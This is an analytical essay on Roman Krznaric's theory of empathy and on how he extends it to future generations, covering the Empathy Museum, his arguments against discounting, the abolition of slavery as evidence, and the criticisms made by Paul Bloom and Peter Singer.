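# Roman Krznaric on empathy as the basis for caring about future generations

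## Krznaric's early work on empathy, outrospection and the Empathy Museum

Roman Krznaric is an Australian-born social philosopher who has published on empathy since at least 2007. By 2008 he was applying it to people not yet born, and he later wrote a book on long-term thinking, *The Good Ancestor* (2020). He trained as a political scientist, earned his doctorate at the University of Essex and taught sociology and politics at several British universities, then left academia to write for the general public. He uses "empathy" to mean imagining oneself in another person's place, understanding their feelings and perspective, and letting this understanding guide one's actions.

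### Conversations with strangers

In his 2014 book on empathy, Krznaric traces his interest in the subject to his mid-twenties, when he lived briefly with Mayan refugees in the Guatemalan jungle. Children there were dying for lack of medical care, and the refugees told him about massacres by the army. He also gives a more private reason. His mother died when he was ten, and he became withdrawn and found it hard to share other people's sorrows or joys. He came to think that his research was an unconscious attempt to recover what he had lost.

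Krznaric learned a method for approaching strangers from Theodore Zeldin, an Oxford historian of France and of the emotions. Krznaric (2026) describes their work together in an obituary, *Theodore Zeldin and The Oxford Muse*. They met at a dinner, where Krznaric brought written answers to about twenty questions Zeldin had written, including "What are the limits of your compassion?" Zeldin offered him a job a few days later, and from 2003 to 2006 Krznaric ran The Oxford Muse, the charitable foundation Zeldin had set up to create conversations between strangers. He recruited dozens of student volunteers, who wrote self-portraits and then put the same questions to college cleaners, gardeners, factory workers and others around the city. The volunteers wrote up each conversation in the speaker's own words, with the speaker's approval.

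One of the portraits Krznaric made himself was of Alan Human, a man with schizophrenia who had lived on the streets for years and had been in psychiatric hospitals seventeen times. Human also had an Oxford degree in philosophy, politics and economics. Krznaric (2007) tells the story in *Empathy and the Art of Living*, a booklet he wrote soon after leaving the foundation. The two men recorded two conversations of about three hours each, on love, fear and changing priorities, and Krznaric answered the questions as well as asking them. They became friends. Human's arguments helped persuade Krznaric to try vegetarianism. Krznaric also became more patient with a relative who had schizophrenia and more willing to stop and talk to people begging.

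At the foundation's Conversation Meals, strangers sat in pairs for two hours with a "menu" of questions about their lives. Krznaric had long held another prejudice, that anyone rich was a snob without compassion. He had begun to doubt this when he interviewed Guatemalan plantation owners for his doctoral thesis, and talking with business people and heiresses at the meals about loneliness and lack of confidence made him doubt it more.

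These are one man's reports about himself, so they don't show how often such conversations change people. But they explain the form his theory took. He had guessed wrongly about a homeless man and about the rich, and in both cases he found out by talking to them.

### Why he favours perspective-taking

In *The Empathy Effect*, a paper for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, Krznaric (2015) distinguishes two kinds of empathy. Affective empathy is sharing or mirroring another person's emotion. Cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking, is understanding how another person sees the world. If a child is crying in anguish, an onlooker who also feels anguish is experiencing affective empathy, while one who tries to work out what is going through the child's mind and why it is crying is using cognitive empathy. An onlooker who feels pity is experiencing sympathy, because pity is not what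 the child feels. Krznaric adds that the two kinds of empathy reinforce each other in practice.

Krznaric favours cognitive empathy, or perspective-taking, partly because people can practise it on purpose. In the 2007 booklet he observes that psychologists usually treat the sharing of emotion as innate and largely outside our control, whereas perspective-taking owes more to upbringing and effort. Roots of Empathy, a Canadian school programme he often cites, is meant to teach perspective-taking. A baby visits a classroom regularly through the year, and the pupils discuss what it may be thinking and what makes it cry or smile.

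Krznaric relies on an experiment by the psychologist Dan Batson to show that a simple instruction can prompt perspective-taking. Batson played two groups of American students a recording of a woman whose parents had just died in a car accident. He told one group to attend to the objective facts and the other to imagine her experiences and feelings. The second group reported more empathy and offered more time and money to help her. This is good evidence for an immediate effect in a laboratory, with one identifiable person in distress, but more evidence would be needed to show that the instruction can create the lasting habit Krznaric hopes to encourage.

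His other reason is that perspective-taking shows what people need. After an earthquake or flood, donors send old clothes, blankets and teddy bears when the victims may want sanitation or trauma counselling. The donors feel a lot of sympathy, but they have not considered the disaster from the victims' point of view.

Krznaric notes in his own book that psychopaths can enter another person's mind without forming an emotional bond with them, so perspective-taking can't be enough to make somebody care. His definition deals with this by requiring that the understanding guide one's actions, but a con artist's understanding guides his actions too. Krznaric needs perspective-taking to produce concern in most people most of the time. That is a psychological claim, which no definition could establish, but Batson's result supports it.

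The same interest in other people's actual needs leads Krznaric to reject the Golden Rule, "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", as an account of empathy. The rule starts from one's own wishes and assumes that others share them. Krznaric points out that I may like chicken soup and you may not. He is fond of George Bernard Shaw's joke that one should not follow the rule because other people "may have different tastes", and he describes empathy as discovering what those tastes are.

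This objection also applies to careless empathy. In 2007 Krznaric praised Gandhi's test for moments of doubt, which is to recall the poorest and weakest person you have seen and ask whether the step you are considering will be of any use to them. Krznaric then asked how anybody would know what that person needs. He wrote that imagination alone is not enough, because we risk imposing our own desires on others. He recommended informing it by learning about people from books, films and art, by talking with them, and by experiencing something of how they live. As an example of such experience, he described a telephone sales job he had hated in Sydney. Years later, he was still polite to sales callers who interrupted his dinner.

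### Outrospection

The 2007 booklet also contains "outrospection", the word that made Krznaric known. It means learning who one is and how to live by exploring other people's lives, in contrast to introspection. The idea reached a much larger audience in December 2012, when the RSA, a London society that holds public lectures, released an animated film of a talk he had given there. According to the Empathy Library's summary of the film, he argues that people became too inward-looking in the twentieth century and that the twenty-first should be an age of outrospection. His model is George Orwell, who lived and worked among the poor before writing *Down and Out in Paris and London*. Krznaric calls him "one of the great empathic adventurers of the 20th century" (Open Culture, 2012, *The Power of Outrospection*).

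Krznaric gives evidence for the historical half of this claim in the 2014 book. About 4 per cent of Americans had tried psychotherapy in 1940 and 14 per cent by the late 1950s, and the number of practising therapists grew eightfold between 1950 and 1975. He quotes the philosopher Peter Singer, who moved to New York in the 1970s and found colleagues spending up to a quarter of their salaries on therapy, with no visible benefit. Singer thought they would have done better to get off the couch and help people in Bangladesh or Ethiopia. Krznaric finds this too harsh, since therapy had transformed his own life, and he asks only for a better balance between looking inwards and outwards.

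He also says that the age of introspection failed by its own standards, because life satisfaction in Western countries has barely risen while depression and anxiety have increased. This is the weaker part of his case, since unhappiness could itself explain why therapy spread, and Krznaric offers nothing to separate that explanation from his own. The case for outrospection doesn't depend on this claim, because one can learn about oneself from Alan Human whether or not introspection failed.

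### *Homo empathicus* and the six habits

Krznaric published *Empathy: Why It Matters, and How to Get It* in 2014, also published as *Empathy: A Handbook for Revolution*. He begins by arguing that humans are *homo empathicus*, a species with a natural capacity for empathy alongside its selfish drives, whereas thinkers from Hobbes to Freud taught that people are basically selfish. He offers three kinds of evidence. Neuroscientists have identified a ten-part brain circuit, and damage to it can impair a person's ability to understand what others feel. Evolutionary biologists such as Frans de Waal argue that empathy developed because parents had to respond to their offspring and group members had to cooperate to survive. Child psychologists have found that three-year-olds can take another person's point of view.

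Together these findings are strong evidence that the capacity for empathy exists. Krznaric also calls the empathic side of human nature "just as strong" as the selfish side, but none of the three lines of research compares the strength of the two. If empathy evolved, as de Waal argues, for the care of children and cooperation within a group, we would expect people to feel it more easily for those close at hand than for everyone else.

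The rest of the argument turns on a gap between capacity and use. Around 98 per cent of people can empathise, Krznaric says, drawing on the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, yet societies suffer from what Barack Obama called an "empathy deficit". His main evidence is an analysis of questionnaires from nearly 14,000 American college students over thirty years, in which both kinds of empathy declined, most steeply after 2000. The students were rating themselves, and Krznaric himself advises caution about such scores. If the capacity is there and people underuse it, the remedy is practice, which he organises into six habits:

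1. Switch on your empathic brain: accept that empathy is part of human nature and can grow throughout life.
2. Make the imaginative leap: make a conscious effort to see things as other people do, including one's enemies.
3. Seek experiential adventures: enter lives and cultures unlike one's own through direct immersion.
4. Practise the craft of conversation: be curious about strangers, listen hard and drop one's emotional mask.
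5. Travel in your armchair: reach other minds through art, literature, film and online networks.
6. Inspire a revolution: generate empathy on a mass scale to change society, and extend its skills to the natural world.

Experience, conversation and learning, his three routes from 2007, reappear here as the third, fourth and fifth habits. His main example of the habit of experience is Patricia Moore, who was a 26-year-old designer in New York. When she suggested a refrigerator door that someone with arthritis could open, a senior colleague told her, "we don't design for those people." Between 1979 and 1982 she visited more than a hundred North American cities disguised as an 85-year-old woman, with clouded glasses, plugged ears and splints that kept her from bending her limbs. She climbed subway stairs, pushed at heavy shop doors and struggled with can openers. Afterwards she designed kitchen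 tools with thick rubber handles and campaigned for the rights of older people. Her case fits Krznaric's definition of empathy because she imagined another person's life, learned what it was like and acted on that knowledge.

He uses "revolution" to mean a change in how people treat one another, which he considers more radical than new laws or governments. The four barriers to it are prejudice, authority, distance and denial. Prejudice makes people see a stereotype instead of a person. Authority can override concern, as it did in Stanley Milgram's experiments, where many volunteers obeyed orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Krznaric had discussed denial in a 2008 essay, *Empathy and Climate Change*, as one of the explanations scholars give for meagre foreign aid. On this explanation, people in rich countries avoid facing both the plight of the poor and their own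 responsibility for it.

Distance is the barrier to empathy most relevant to future people. According to the book-summary site SoBrief, the book covers spatial, social and temporal distance. In his introduction, Krznaric attributes stalled talks on carbon emissions to "our inability to put ourselves in the shoes of future generations". But he mentions this only in passing, in a list of current failures of empathy that also includes the war in Syria and the gap between rich and poor. The objection about distance that he sets out to answer concerns people in faraway places. Critics also call empathy biased because we prefer those near to us.

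### The Empathy Museum

Krznaric had called for an empathy museum in the RSA film, and he took the idea to the artist Clare Patey, who became its artistic director and devises its exhibits. The museum opened in 2015 on London's South Bank with *A Mile in My Shoes*, a shoe shop inside a giant shoebox. Visitors put on a real person's shoes in their own size, then walk in them while listening through headphones to the owner telling a story from their life. The storytellers include a Syrian refugee, a neurosurgeon, a sex worker and Ramla Ali, who fled Somalia as a child and boxed in secret for about ten years before her mother found out.

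In 2016 the Health Foundation, a British charity, helped create an edition of the exhibition with 35 pairs of shoes and stories from people who work in or use health and social care, and took it to the House of Commons for a week. By the time the exhibition reached Sydney, it had visited more than 35 locations, including São Paulo, Denver and Perth, according to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *A Mile in My Shoes* (2020). Its collection has since grown to more than 800 stories in nine languages. The Empathy Museum reports 125,000 visitors and 86 presentations in 15 countries across all its projects.

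Students and staff of New York University contributed stories to NYU's *A Mile in My Shoes* in autumn 2025. Deepali Babuta (2025) describes her visit in *My Experience at a Mile in My Shoes*, where she found 15 to 20 pairs of shoes to choose from. Natalia Jedlinska, a student from Poland, picked the same white trainers she had arrived in. Their owner said people had called him delusional for applying to the university. Jedlinska, whose decision to move abroad had struck many people as crazy, said the story was very personal for her and left her feeling less alone. She benefited from hearing a story that closely resembled her own, whereas Krznaric's objection to the Golden Rule concerned people whose lives and wishes differ from ours.

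There appears to be no published evaluation of whether the exhibition makes visitors more empathic or changes what they do afterwards. Its hosts report attendance figures and favourable comments. There is slightly more evidence for Dialogue in the Dark, an older exhibition in which blind guides lead visitors through darkened rooms. Krznaric cites assessments in which 80 per cent of visitors said it had changed their attitude and behaviour towards visually impaired people, but these are self-reports from people who chose to go.

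The evidence for conversation also doesn't automatically apply to the museum. Krznaric draws on a 2006 review of 515 studies by the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp, who found that face-to-face contact between groups usually reduces prejudice. He says this typically happens when the groups meet regularly, cooperate and share goals. A visitor to the shoebox hears a recording of one person, once, and can't ask the speaker questions.

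## How Krznaric extends empathy to people not yet born

Krznaric made his case for empathy with future people in his August 2008 essay *Empathy and Climate Change*. He begins with Jenna Meredith, from Hull in northern England. A flood destroyed her home in June 2007, six months after she stopped paying for insurance, and she told a radio interviewer that people in Hull were living like refugees in the Third World. Oxfam then invited her to eastern India to meet villagers who had lost their homes to floods. One of them, Annapurna Beheri, had also lost her family's small shop and was living in a corrugated shack. Meredith came home after a week determined to campaign for aid and against global warming.

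Krznaric contrasts her with the millions of people in rich countries who know about climate change and do little about it. They replace a few light bulbs, but they keep flying on holiday and don't want to pay higher taxes. Campaigners have argued that acting now will cost less than living with the damage, and that we have a moral duty not to harm others through our emissions, but neither argument has moved people to do enough. Krznaric thinks they lack empathy across space, with those whom floods and droughts are already hurting, and through time, with those who will inherit the effects. He concludes that creating both kinds of empathy is one of the most powerful ways to turn knowledge into action.

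The failure of two approaches doesn't show that a third would work. Krznaric writes that there is "little historical evidence" that people make major efforts for unborn generations on moral grounds. But his main historical evidence for empathy, the British campaign against the slave trade, concerns people who were alive at the time. He also concedes that people have made their greatest sacrifices when they feared for their own safety, as when Britain and the United States introduced rationing in the Second World War. He answers that disasters big enough to frighten rich countries may come too late to prevent further ones.

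Krznaric gives several reasons why future people get so little attention. Politicians face an election every four or five years. Our concern weakens from children to great-grandchildren, and almost vanishes for unrelated people a century away. We even neglect our own future selves, as smokers do. He contrasts this with the shoguns who ruled Japan in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and planted trees on a huge scale to reverse deforestation. They expected their descendants to inherit their power, so their long-term policy came from family interest and needed no empathy with strangers.

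### Why he rejects discounting

Economists who weigh the costs of climate change usually apply discounting, which gives costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a loss of *L* dollars in *t* years counts today as *L*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. Krznaric gives the example of a $100 loss in 2057, 50 years after his starting date, at a rate of 5 per cent. That loss counts today as 100/1.05^50, or roughly $9, so it would not be worth spending more than that now to prevent it. Without discounting, it would be worth spending up to $100. At 5 per cent, a $100 loss a century away would justify spending only 76 cents.

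Krznaric calls discounting the future "extremely unethical". He argues that if all human beings are equal, we can't refuse to act today on the grounds that later generations should pay more of the cost. He quotes the Cambridge philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1928 that discounting was "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The remark suits Krznaric, who hopes to strengthen people's imagination.

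Equality is a good reason not to give a person's wellbeing less weight because she lives later. However, Krznaric's example is about money, and there are other reasons to discount money. At 5 per cent interest, the $9 would grow to about $103 in fifty years, enough to compensate for the loss if somebody did invest it and pass on the proceeds. Future people may also be richer, in which case $100 would matter less to them. Krznaric addressed this last point in 2020 on the FUTURES Podcast's *Cultivating Long Term Thinking w/ Roman Krznaric*, where he said that no amount of money in your pocket could reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. This reply is strong for damage that money can't repair, but weaker for the loss of income in his own example. Krznaric chose a better target in *The Empathy Effect*, where he objects to giving less value to the "utility", or wellbeing, of future people.

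### Three methods and three proposals

The 2008 essay reuses the three methods from the 2007 booklet, under the names education, conversation and experience. For each, Krznaric suggests one project about people far away and one about people in the future.

| Method | Empathy across space | Empathy through time |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Climate Diaries: members of a group each follow the effects of climate change in one developing country for a month | Climate Tales: schoolchildren write stories from the viewpoint of their own future grandchildren |
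| Conversation | Climate Pals: people in rich and poor countries talk one to one online | Climate Conversation Camp: adults and young people meet every year to discuss the future effects of climate change |
| Experience | Climate Corp: young Europeans spend a year living with a community hit by climate change | Climate Futures Museum: visitors go through a simulated flood, drought or hurricane |

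Climate Tales comes from an Oxfam exercise for primary schools, in which pupils imagine Britain in fifty years and write as a grandchild who is their current age. Politicians would attend the camp, whose theme one year might be "Life in London in 2100". In the museum, visitors might put on life jackets and be tossed about in a dinghy in a wave machine. Krznaric found almost no projects of this last kind in 2008. In *The Empathy Effect* he later pointed to Klima X, an exhibition that opened at the Finnish Science Centre in 2012. The organisers flooded the space, and visitors waded through it in waterproof boots.

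People not yet born can't correct the way these projects imagine them, whereas a Climate Pal in Bangladesh can tell you that you have misunderstood her life. A pupil who invents a grandchild for a Climate Tale can draw only on what the pupil already knows. Young people at the camp can talk about their own hopes for 2060, but they are guessing about the wishes of somebody born in 2150. The museum could teach visitors what a flood is like without telling them much about the people who will live through one.

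### From the climate essay to *The Good Ancestor*

Krznaric returned to the subject in *The Empathy Effect*, adding some psychology. Human brains evolved to deal with food and predators close at hand, and surveys suggest that people struggle to imagine the future beyond ten to twenty years. He therefore recommends replacing statistics with stories about particular individuals. He also wants art and television that help us imagine how future generations "might judge us". Similarly, in the 2008 essay he wanted drivers and air passengers to feel that future generations were watching them. Feeling watched may change what people do, but it differs from empathy because it makes them think about their own conduct instead of somebody else's life.

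Krznaric's 2014 book on empathy has little about future people. He explained why in 2021 on the podcast Two Pages with MBS, saying, "I almost found it too difficult". His 2008 essay had proposed three projects for extending empathy to future people, but it tells readers to imagine themselves into the lives of strangers in distant times without explaining how they would know if they had imagined correctly. He described the same difficulty in a 2020 interview with Caspar Henderson, *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, where he said he had struggled for years with how to empathise with people "who you cannot talk to, whose lives you can barely imagine."

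He told Henderson that this was one of three reasons for writing *The Good Ancestor*. Another was that many people called for long-term thinking but few could say what it was. The third was his belief that humanity treats the future as a colony. Britain took Australia under the doctrine of *terra nullius* ("nobody's land"), and Krznaric says we now treat the future as *tempus nullius* ("nobody's time"), leaving it ecological damage and nuclear waste as if no one will live there.

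### The ninetieth birthday

An exercise at a workshop in south-west England helped persuade Krznaric to write the book. The participants stood in a field with their eyes closed, and each pictured a young person they cared about. Krznaric chose his ten-year-old daughter. He took a step forward and imagined her thirty years later, with her joys and sufferings. After another step he imagined her ninetieth birthday party and looked out of the window to see what kind of world it was. She was about to make a speech when she noticed a photograph of him, her dead ancestor, and decided to tell the guests about the legacy he had left her. Each participant then wrote the speech down.

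Krznaric told Two Pages with MBS that his hair stood on end at the thought that his daughter could easily be alive in 2100, and her grandchildren near the end of the twenty-second century. For him, the distant future had become "an intimate family fact".

The exercise draws on at least two motives besides empathy: Krznaric's love for a child he already knows, and his wish to be remembered well, since the speech is about him. Neither extends automatically to an unborn stranger, who will not know his name. Imagining his daughter's joys and sufferings does count as empathy by his definition, but he can draw on having known her since birth.

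In an interview with Sarah Darmody, *A Conversation with Roman Krznaric*, he later described a version that goes further. In it, someone places his daughter's first great-grandchild in her arms, and she wonders what the baby will need in the decades ahead. It will need other people, air to breathe, food and a living world. Krznaric calls this a bridge from the personal to the transcendental, because he can't protect the baby without protecting much of what everyone else depends on.

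This works for a stable climate, which a family can't keep for itself, but not for things that people can reserve for their own descendants. Krznaric himself gives counterexamples. He describes aristocrats whose only long-term aim is to pass on the manor house. He also criticises Norway, which saves for its own future citizens while selling oil and gas whose emissions will harm people elsewhere.

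### Where empathy enters the book

*The Good Ancestor* offers six ways to think long term, which Krznaric summarises in the Long Now Foundation's *Six Ways to Think Long Term*. The foundation, where he is a research fellow, promotes thinking on a scale of 10,000 years. Krznaric treats a hundred years as the minimum for long-term thinking.

1. Deep-time humility: recognise that human history is a moment in the history of the universe.
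2. Legacy mindset: ask how people in the future will remember us.
3. Intergenerational justice: consider what we owe to later generations, as some Native American peoples do when they weigh a decision's effects seven generations ahead.
4. Cathedral thinking: start projects that will take longer than a lifetime.
5. Holistic forecasting: map several possible paths for civilisation, from breakdown to transformation.
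6. Transcendent goal: aim for humanity to thrive within the limits of one planet.

Krznaric doesn't call any of these empathy. The legacy mindset, his favourite, comes closest to the birthday exercise, and he uses it to persuade. He found that British MPs of every party and the heads of large energy companies understood the wish to leave a legacy. He also told the journalist Huw Morris that 6 per cent of people in the UK leave money to charity in their wills, rising to 12 per cent if someone asks them to and 17 per cent if someone asks whether they feel passionate about a cause. This is decent evidence that a prompt can change what people leave behind, but not that they empathised with anyone, and the money may go to people alive today.

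Krznaric's argument for intergenerational justice, which he calls the Baton, draws on empathy more directly. In a passage published by Voice for Arran, a Scottish community magazine, he calls the Golden Rule an "ancient empathic principle" and extends it to future generations, arguing that we should treat them as we would have wanted past generations to treat us. Yet he had earlier rejected the Golden Rule as an account of empathy because people's tastes differ. This objection doesn't undermine the Baton if it only forbids harm, since hardly anybody wants to live beside leaking nuclear waste. The Baton is less useful for deciding what else to leave future generations, because tastes matter in those decisions.

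The book also revises the idea of *homo empathicus*. Krznaric says we have a "marshmallow brain" that seeks immediate rewards, named after the experiment in which children could earn a second marshmallow by not eating the first for fifteen minutes. He says we also have an "acorn brain", centred in the front of the cortex, which plans ahead. A chimpanzee will strip a branch to fish for termites, but it won't make a dozen such tools for next week. In his interview with Henderson, he compares recognising the acorn brain to discovering that humans are empathic as well as selfish. In both cases, he says, people underestimate a capacity they could learn to use.

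The acorn brain lets people plan ahead and affect the distant future, but they also need a reason to care about the people who will be alive then. Somebody saving for a pension uses it for her own benefit, and Krznaric notes that Hitler planned a Thousand Year Reich.

### Imagining people nobody can talk to

Krznaric wrote in 2007 that if we rely on imagination alone, we risk imposing our own desires on others, and he recommended conversation as one way to correct this. Nobody can talk with the unborn, and their values may differ from ours in ways we can't foresee.

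Krznaric replied to part of this on the FUTURES Podcast. He expects humans in the next couple of hundred years to be "quite like us", even if they are partly machine, and to fall in love, care about purpose and get anxious. He sees danger only if they change so much that we no longer recognise the same kinds of empathy in them. He also replies that we know what any living creature needs. Following the biologist Janine Benyus, he says other species survive for thousands of generations by taking care of the place that will take care of their offspring.

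These are good reasons to protect air, water and soil, but they don't help a government decide whether people in 2200 would rather inherit more forest or more wealth. Krznaric offers no substitute for conversation as a way to learn such preferences.

In *Feeling Emotions for Future People* (2023), Sacco and Andina, two philosophers at the University of Turin, suggest that we feel little for the unborn largely because we know no details about them. They think this is a bigger obstacle than our preference for the present, which many writers blame. The fact that future people don't exist can't be the whole explanation, they point out, because we cry over dead grandparents and characters in novels, who don't exist now either. In one experiment they cite, people were willing to give almost twice as much towards a drug for a sick child when they knew her name and age and had seen her photograph.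 They would give more for her than for eight anonymous children. The dead leave letters and photographs and fictional characters have plots, but future people have neither. We also feel less for people who seem unlike us, and the unborn share nothing with us yet.

Their remedy is to tell stories about future people in novels, films and plays. They accept that real future people may turn out differently, because the aim is to create an emotional bond that supports political action. This is close to Krznaric's advice in *The Empathy Effect*, and it is a good answer to the problem of motivation. But we can't learn from such stories what future people will want, since a novelist knows no more about their values than her readers do, and a moving story could even direct concern towards the wrong problem.

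### Three meanings of "foundation"

In *The Empathy Effect*, Krznaric places empathy "at the foundation of collective values". He could mean that empathy motivates people to care, that it justifies their caring, or that it leads to laws.

Krznaric's argument is strongest on what motivates people to act. In 2008 he wrote that rich countries should help poor ones adapt to climate change as a matter of justice, but that he knew from personal experience that such beliefs could not sustain action for distant people. He made the same point about unborn people, saying that arguments from justice and rights can have political force but that we need something more to act on them. Sacco and Andina agree that a theory of justice needs the support of emotions. But that emotion need not always be empathy. The politicians and executives who responded to Krznaric's talk of legacies may have been thinking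 of their reputations or their grandchildren, and he also hopes that people will fall in love with rivers and mountains.

The 2008 essay treats duties of justice as valid whether or not anyone feels empathy. *The Empathy Effect* suggests a stronger role for empathy, quoting the cognitive linguist George Lakoff: "Empathy is the reason that we have the principles of freedom and fairness". If Lakoff means that people came to hold these principles because they could empathise, that may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the principles are correct. If he means that empathy makes them binding, we would owe least to the people we find hardest to imagine, which would be bad for future people.

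Krznaric's 2008 position is stronger, and *The Good Ancestor* contains arguments that fit it. He compares nuclear waste to an arrow that flies through the woods for centuries and may hit somebody long after the archer has gone. He also cites an estimate that 6.75 trillion people will be born in the next 50,000 years if this century's birth rate continues, compared with the 7.7 billion alive when he wrote. A reader who feels nothing for these people can still accept that their lives matter.

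Empathy also can't settle how much to do for each group. The head of a large children's charity told Krznaric that he disliked the manuscript, because children were suffering from malnutrition now and the book asked him to think about people a hundred or a thousand years away. Krznaric admitted this was a moral dilemma. He said he wanted only to bring future children's voices into the room, not to favour them over living children, and that spending on education helps both. Education does help both, but a government with a fixed budget will face other choices where the two groups' interests conflict, and then it needs a principle of fairness.

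Krznaric argues that empathy "opens the door of our moral concern" for a neglected group, and that rights and laws then wedge it open. His examples, such as enslaved people, come from movements on behalf of the living. With future people, he sometimes puts the law first. When he discussed giving rights to the unborn, he said, "You just write it into a law, you just do it." He also told the FUTURES Podcast about a lawyer named Oposa who sued the Philippine government on behalf of 43 children over licences to cut down old forests, and won. Krznaric doesn't say that a wave of public empathy came before the case.

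### His recent work, and AI

The birthday exercise appeared again in September 2024, when EU Scream (2024), a podcast on European politics, interviewed Krznaric. In it, listeners picture a loved one at ninety and the world they want to leave that person, so it again relies on love for someone they know. The interview linked such thought experiments to policy at a time when the European Commission was considering a portfolio for intergenerational fairness. In his 2026 obituary of Zeldin, Krznaric returned to conversation between living strangers.

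AI has appeared in his work mainly as one of several long-term risks. In 2020 he mentioned it to Henderson alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and wealth inequality, and for the Long Now Foundation he gave the example of AI-controlled lethal weapons. He came closest to linking AI with empathy for future generations when he told Morris about Future Design, a Japanese practice in which residents plan their towns as if they lived in 2060. He said their plans become much more radical when they do this, whether the subject is climate change, a pandemic, automation or artificial intelligence.

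## The abolition of slavery as evidence, and the dispute with Paul Bloom and Peter Singer

Krznaric's main historical evidence for the power of empathy is the British campaign against slavery and the slave trade. He relies on *Bury the Chains* (2005), a history of the campaign by the American journalist Adam Hochschild, which he summarises in his 2015 openDemocracy essay *Welcome to the empathy wars*. In the 1780s British planters were working half a million enslaved people to death in the Caribbean, and campaigners wanted the public at home to understand what it might be like to be one of them. They printed tens of thousands of copies of a poster showing how many people a slave ship could hold, published testimony about violence against slaves, and arranged public talks by former slaves. Protests, petitions to Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar followed. Parliament abolished the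 trade in 1807 and voted to end slavery in the colonies in 1833.

In an interview with Majmurek, *Adam Hochschild: We Can Learn from the Abolitionists*, Hochschild described how fast opinion moved. The abolitionists first met in May 1787. Debating societies, where people paid a small fee to hear current issues argued, had hardly discussed slavery for decades, but in February 1788 half of their debates were about it. The campaigners learned that the public wanted to buy eyewitness accounts rather than abstract arguments. Hochschild writes that the abolitionists "placed their hope not in sacred texts but in human empathy", a line quoted in the Empathy Library's entry on *Bury the Chains*.

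Hochschild also thinks the British had experienced something like slavery at home. Naval press gangs seized young men in the streets of port cities and forced them to serve for years at sea. People rioted against this more than 500 times in the eighteenth century, and speakers on street corners called it slavery. Hochschild says that people angry about the press gangs could easily become outraged about the enslavement of Africans.

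Krznaric bases his general model on the abolition of slavery. In this model, cognitive empathy first leads people to care about a neglected group, and laws and rights then secure that concern. In *Why The Empathy Critics Are Wrong*, he applies the model to the American and French Revolutions and to the movements for the rights of women, disabled people, indigenous people and gay people.

Krznaric's second detailed example in *The Empathy Effect* is the evacuation of more than a million British children from the cities to escape the bombing during the Second World War. Fairly well-off people in the countryside took them in. Many of the children were malnourished or had rickets and lice, and some had no shoes. Women's organisations protested, and the government introduced new health, nutrition and education services for children during wartime austerity.

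### How much empathy contributed to abolition

Krznaric treats empathy as one of several causes of the abolition of slavery. The others he lists include slave revolts and the falling profits of the slave economy, but he doesn't say how much each contributed.

Historians have argued for decades about the role of profits in abolition. Eric Williams held in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament abolished the trade. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up a valuable business, and moral pressure explains more of its decision.

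The war with France also helped. *Undermining an Empire*, Commonplace's review of Hochschild's book, describes a bill that Parliament passed a year before abolition as a wartime restriction on French commerce. The abolitionist James Stephen knew that it would also cut off much of the British slave trade, because most British slave traders sold their captives to French or American planters.

Revolts had more to do with the end of slavery itself. The 1807 act left more than 700,000 people enslaved in the West Indies. After a great rebellion broke out in Jamaica at the end of 1831, Parliament held hearings at which army officers and plantation officials warned that rebellions would keep happening. The emancipation bill passed about a year later. According to The New Rambler's *Burn it Down*, Tom Zoellner's book *Island on Fire* treats the rebellion as pivotal, though the reviewer adds that strong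 public feeling spurred political action. When Majmurek asked whether outrage or the economic damage from revolts ended slavery, Hochschild said it was both. Parliament also paid the owners so generously that Hochschild calls emancipation the largest slave sale in history.

The public campaign is therefore a better explanation of why Parliament had to deal with slavery than of when it acted. Half the debates were about slavery by early 1788, but the trade continued for another nineteen years and slavery itself for longer.

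It is also hard to tell how much of the outrage came from empathy. A historian interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* says that in the late eighteenth century people began to value intense feeling instead of trying to contain it, which supports Krznaric. But the historian adds that critics in that period also attacked the legal case for slavery, including the old idea that captors in a just war could enslave prisoners because they had spared their lives. The reviewer in Christianity Today's *Virtuous Like Us?* finds Hochschild's press-gang explanation "unduly narrow" and thinks that religious ideas about empathy and suffering must have changed as well. The Earthbound Report (2018) notes that Hochschild also gives some credit to Britain's free press, good roads and efficient post.

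It is also unclear whether the campaign relied on cognitive empathy in particular. One of its best-known images showed a kneeling slave in chains, with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" The Hooded Utilitarian's *Bury The Chains* takes up Hochschild's own observation that abolitionists preferred to see slaves as helpless victims begging for aid. By Krznaric's definitions, someone who pities the man in that image is showing sympathy rather than empathy. The talks by former slaves fit his account much better, because listeners could learn how the speakers saw their own lives.

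The Quakers complicate the order of events in Krznaric's model. They opposed slavery on principle before the public campaign began, and expelled any member who owned slaves. For years hardly anyone listened, until they allied with sympathetic Anglicans. So a group with a firm principle organised the campaign that stirred the public's empathy, and laws came afterwards. He could reply that the Quakers' principle grew out of empathy, since Hochschild traces it to their own experience of persecution. Even so, empathy and principle seem to have strengthened each other throughout, without one always coming first.

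### Bloom's and Singer's criticisms

Paul Bloom, a psychologist then at Yale, argues that empathy is a bad guide to moral decisions. By empathy he means affective empathy, or feeling what other people feel. In a talk about his book *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight. It makes us help the person it falls on, but it lights up only a few people at a time, and we tend to point it at people who are attractive or similar to us. When the American teenager Natalee Holloway went missing in Aruba in 2005, US television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, where at least tens of thousands of people died.

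Bloom also describes an experiment by the psychologist Dan Batson, whose work Krznaric uses. Batson told people about Sheri Summers, a dying girl who was low on the waiting list for a treatment that would ease her pain. Most refused to move her up, because other children had waited longer or were in greater need. When Batson asked another group to put themselves in her place, they were more willing to move her ahead of the other children.

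The philosopher Peter Singer makes a similar criticism in *The Most Good You Can Do* (2015). According to Krznaric's summary, Singer cites a study in which one group saw a photograph of a child, with her name and age, and could donate towards a $300,000 drug to save her life. Another group saw the same details for eight children, and the same sum would save all of them. People gave more to the single child. The eight had names and faces too, so anonymity can't explain the result. Singer calls this result absurd and thinks that reason should be our main moral guide.

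Insensitivity to numbers matters a great deal for future people because there may be so many of them. In Krznaric's birthday exercise, people picture one descendant at her party. This may make them care about her without making them care more about a billion people than about a million.

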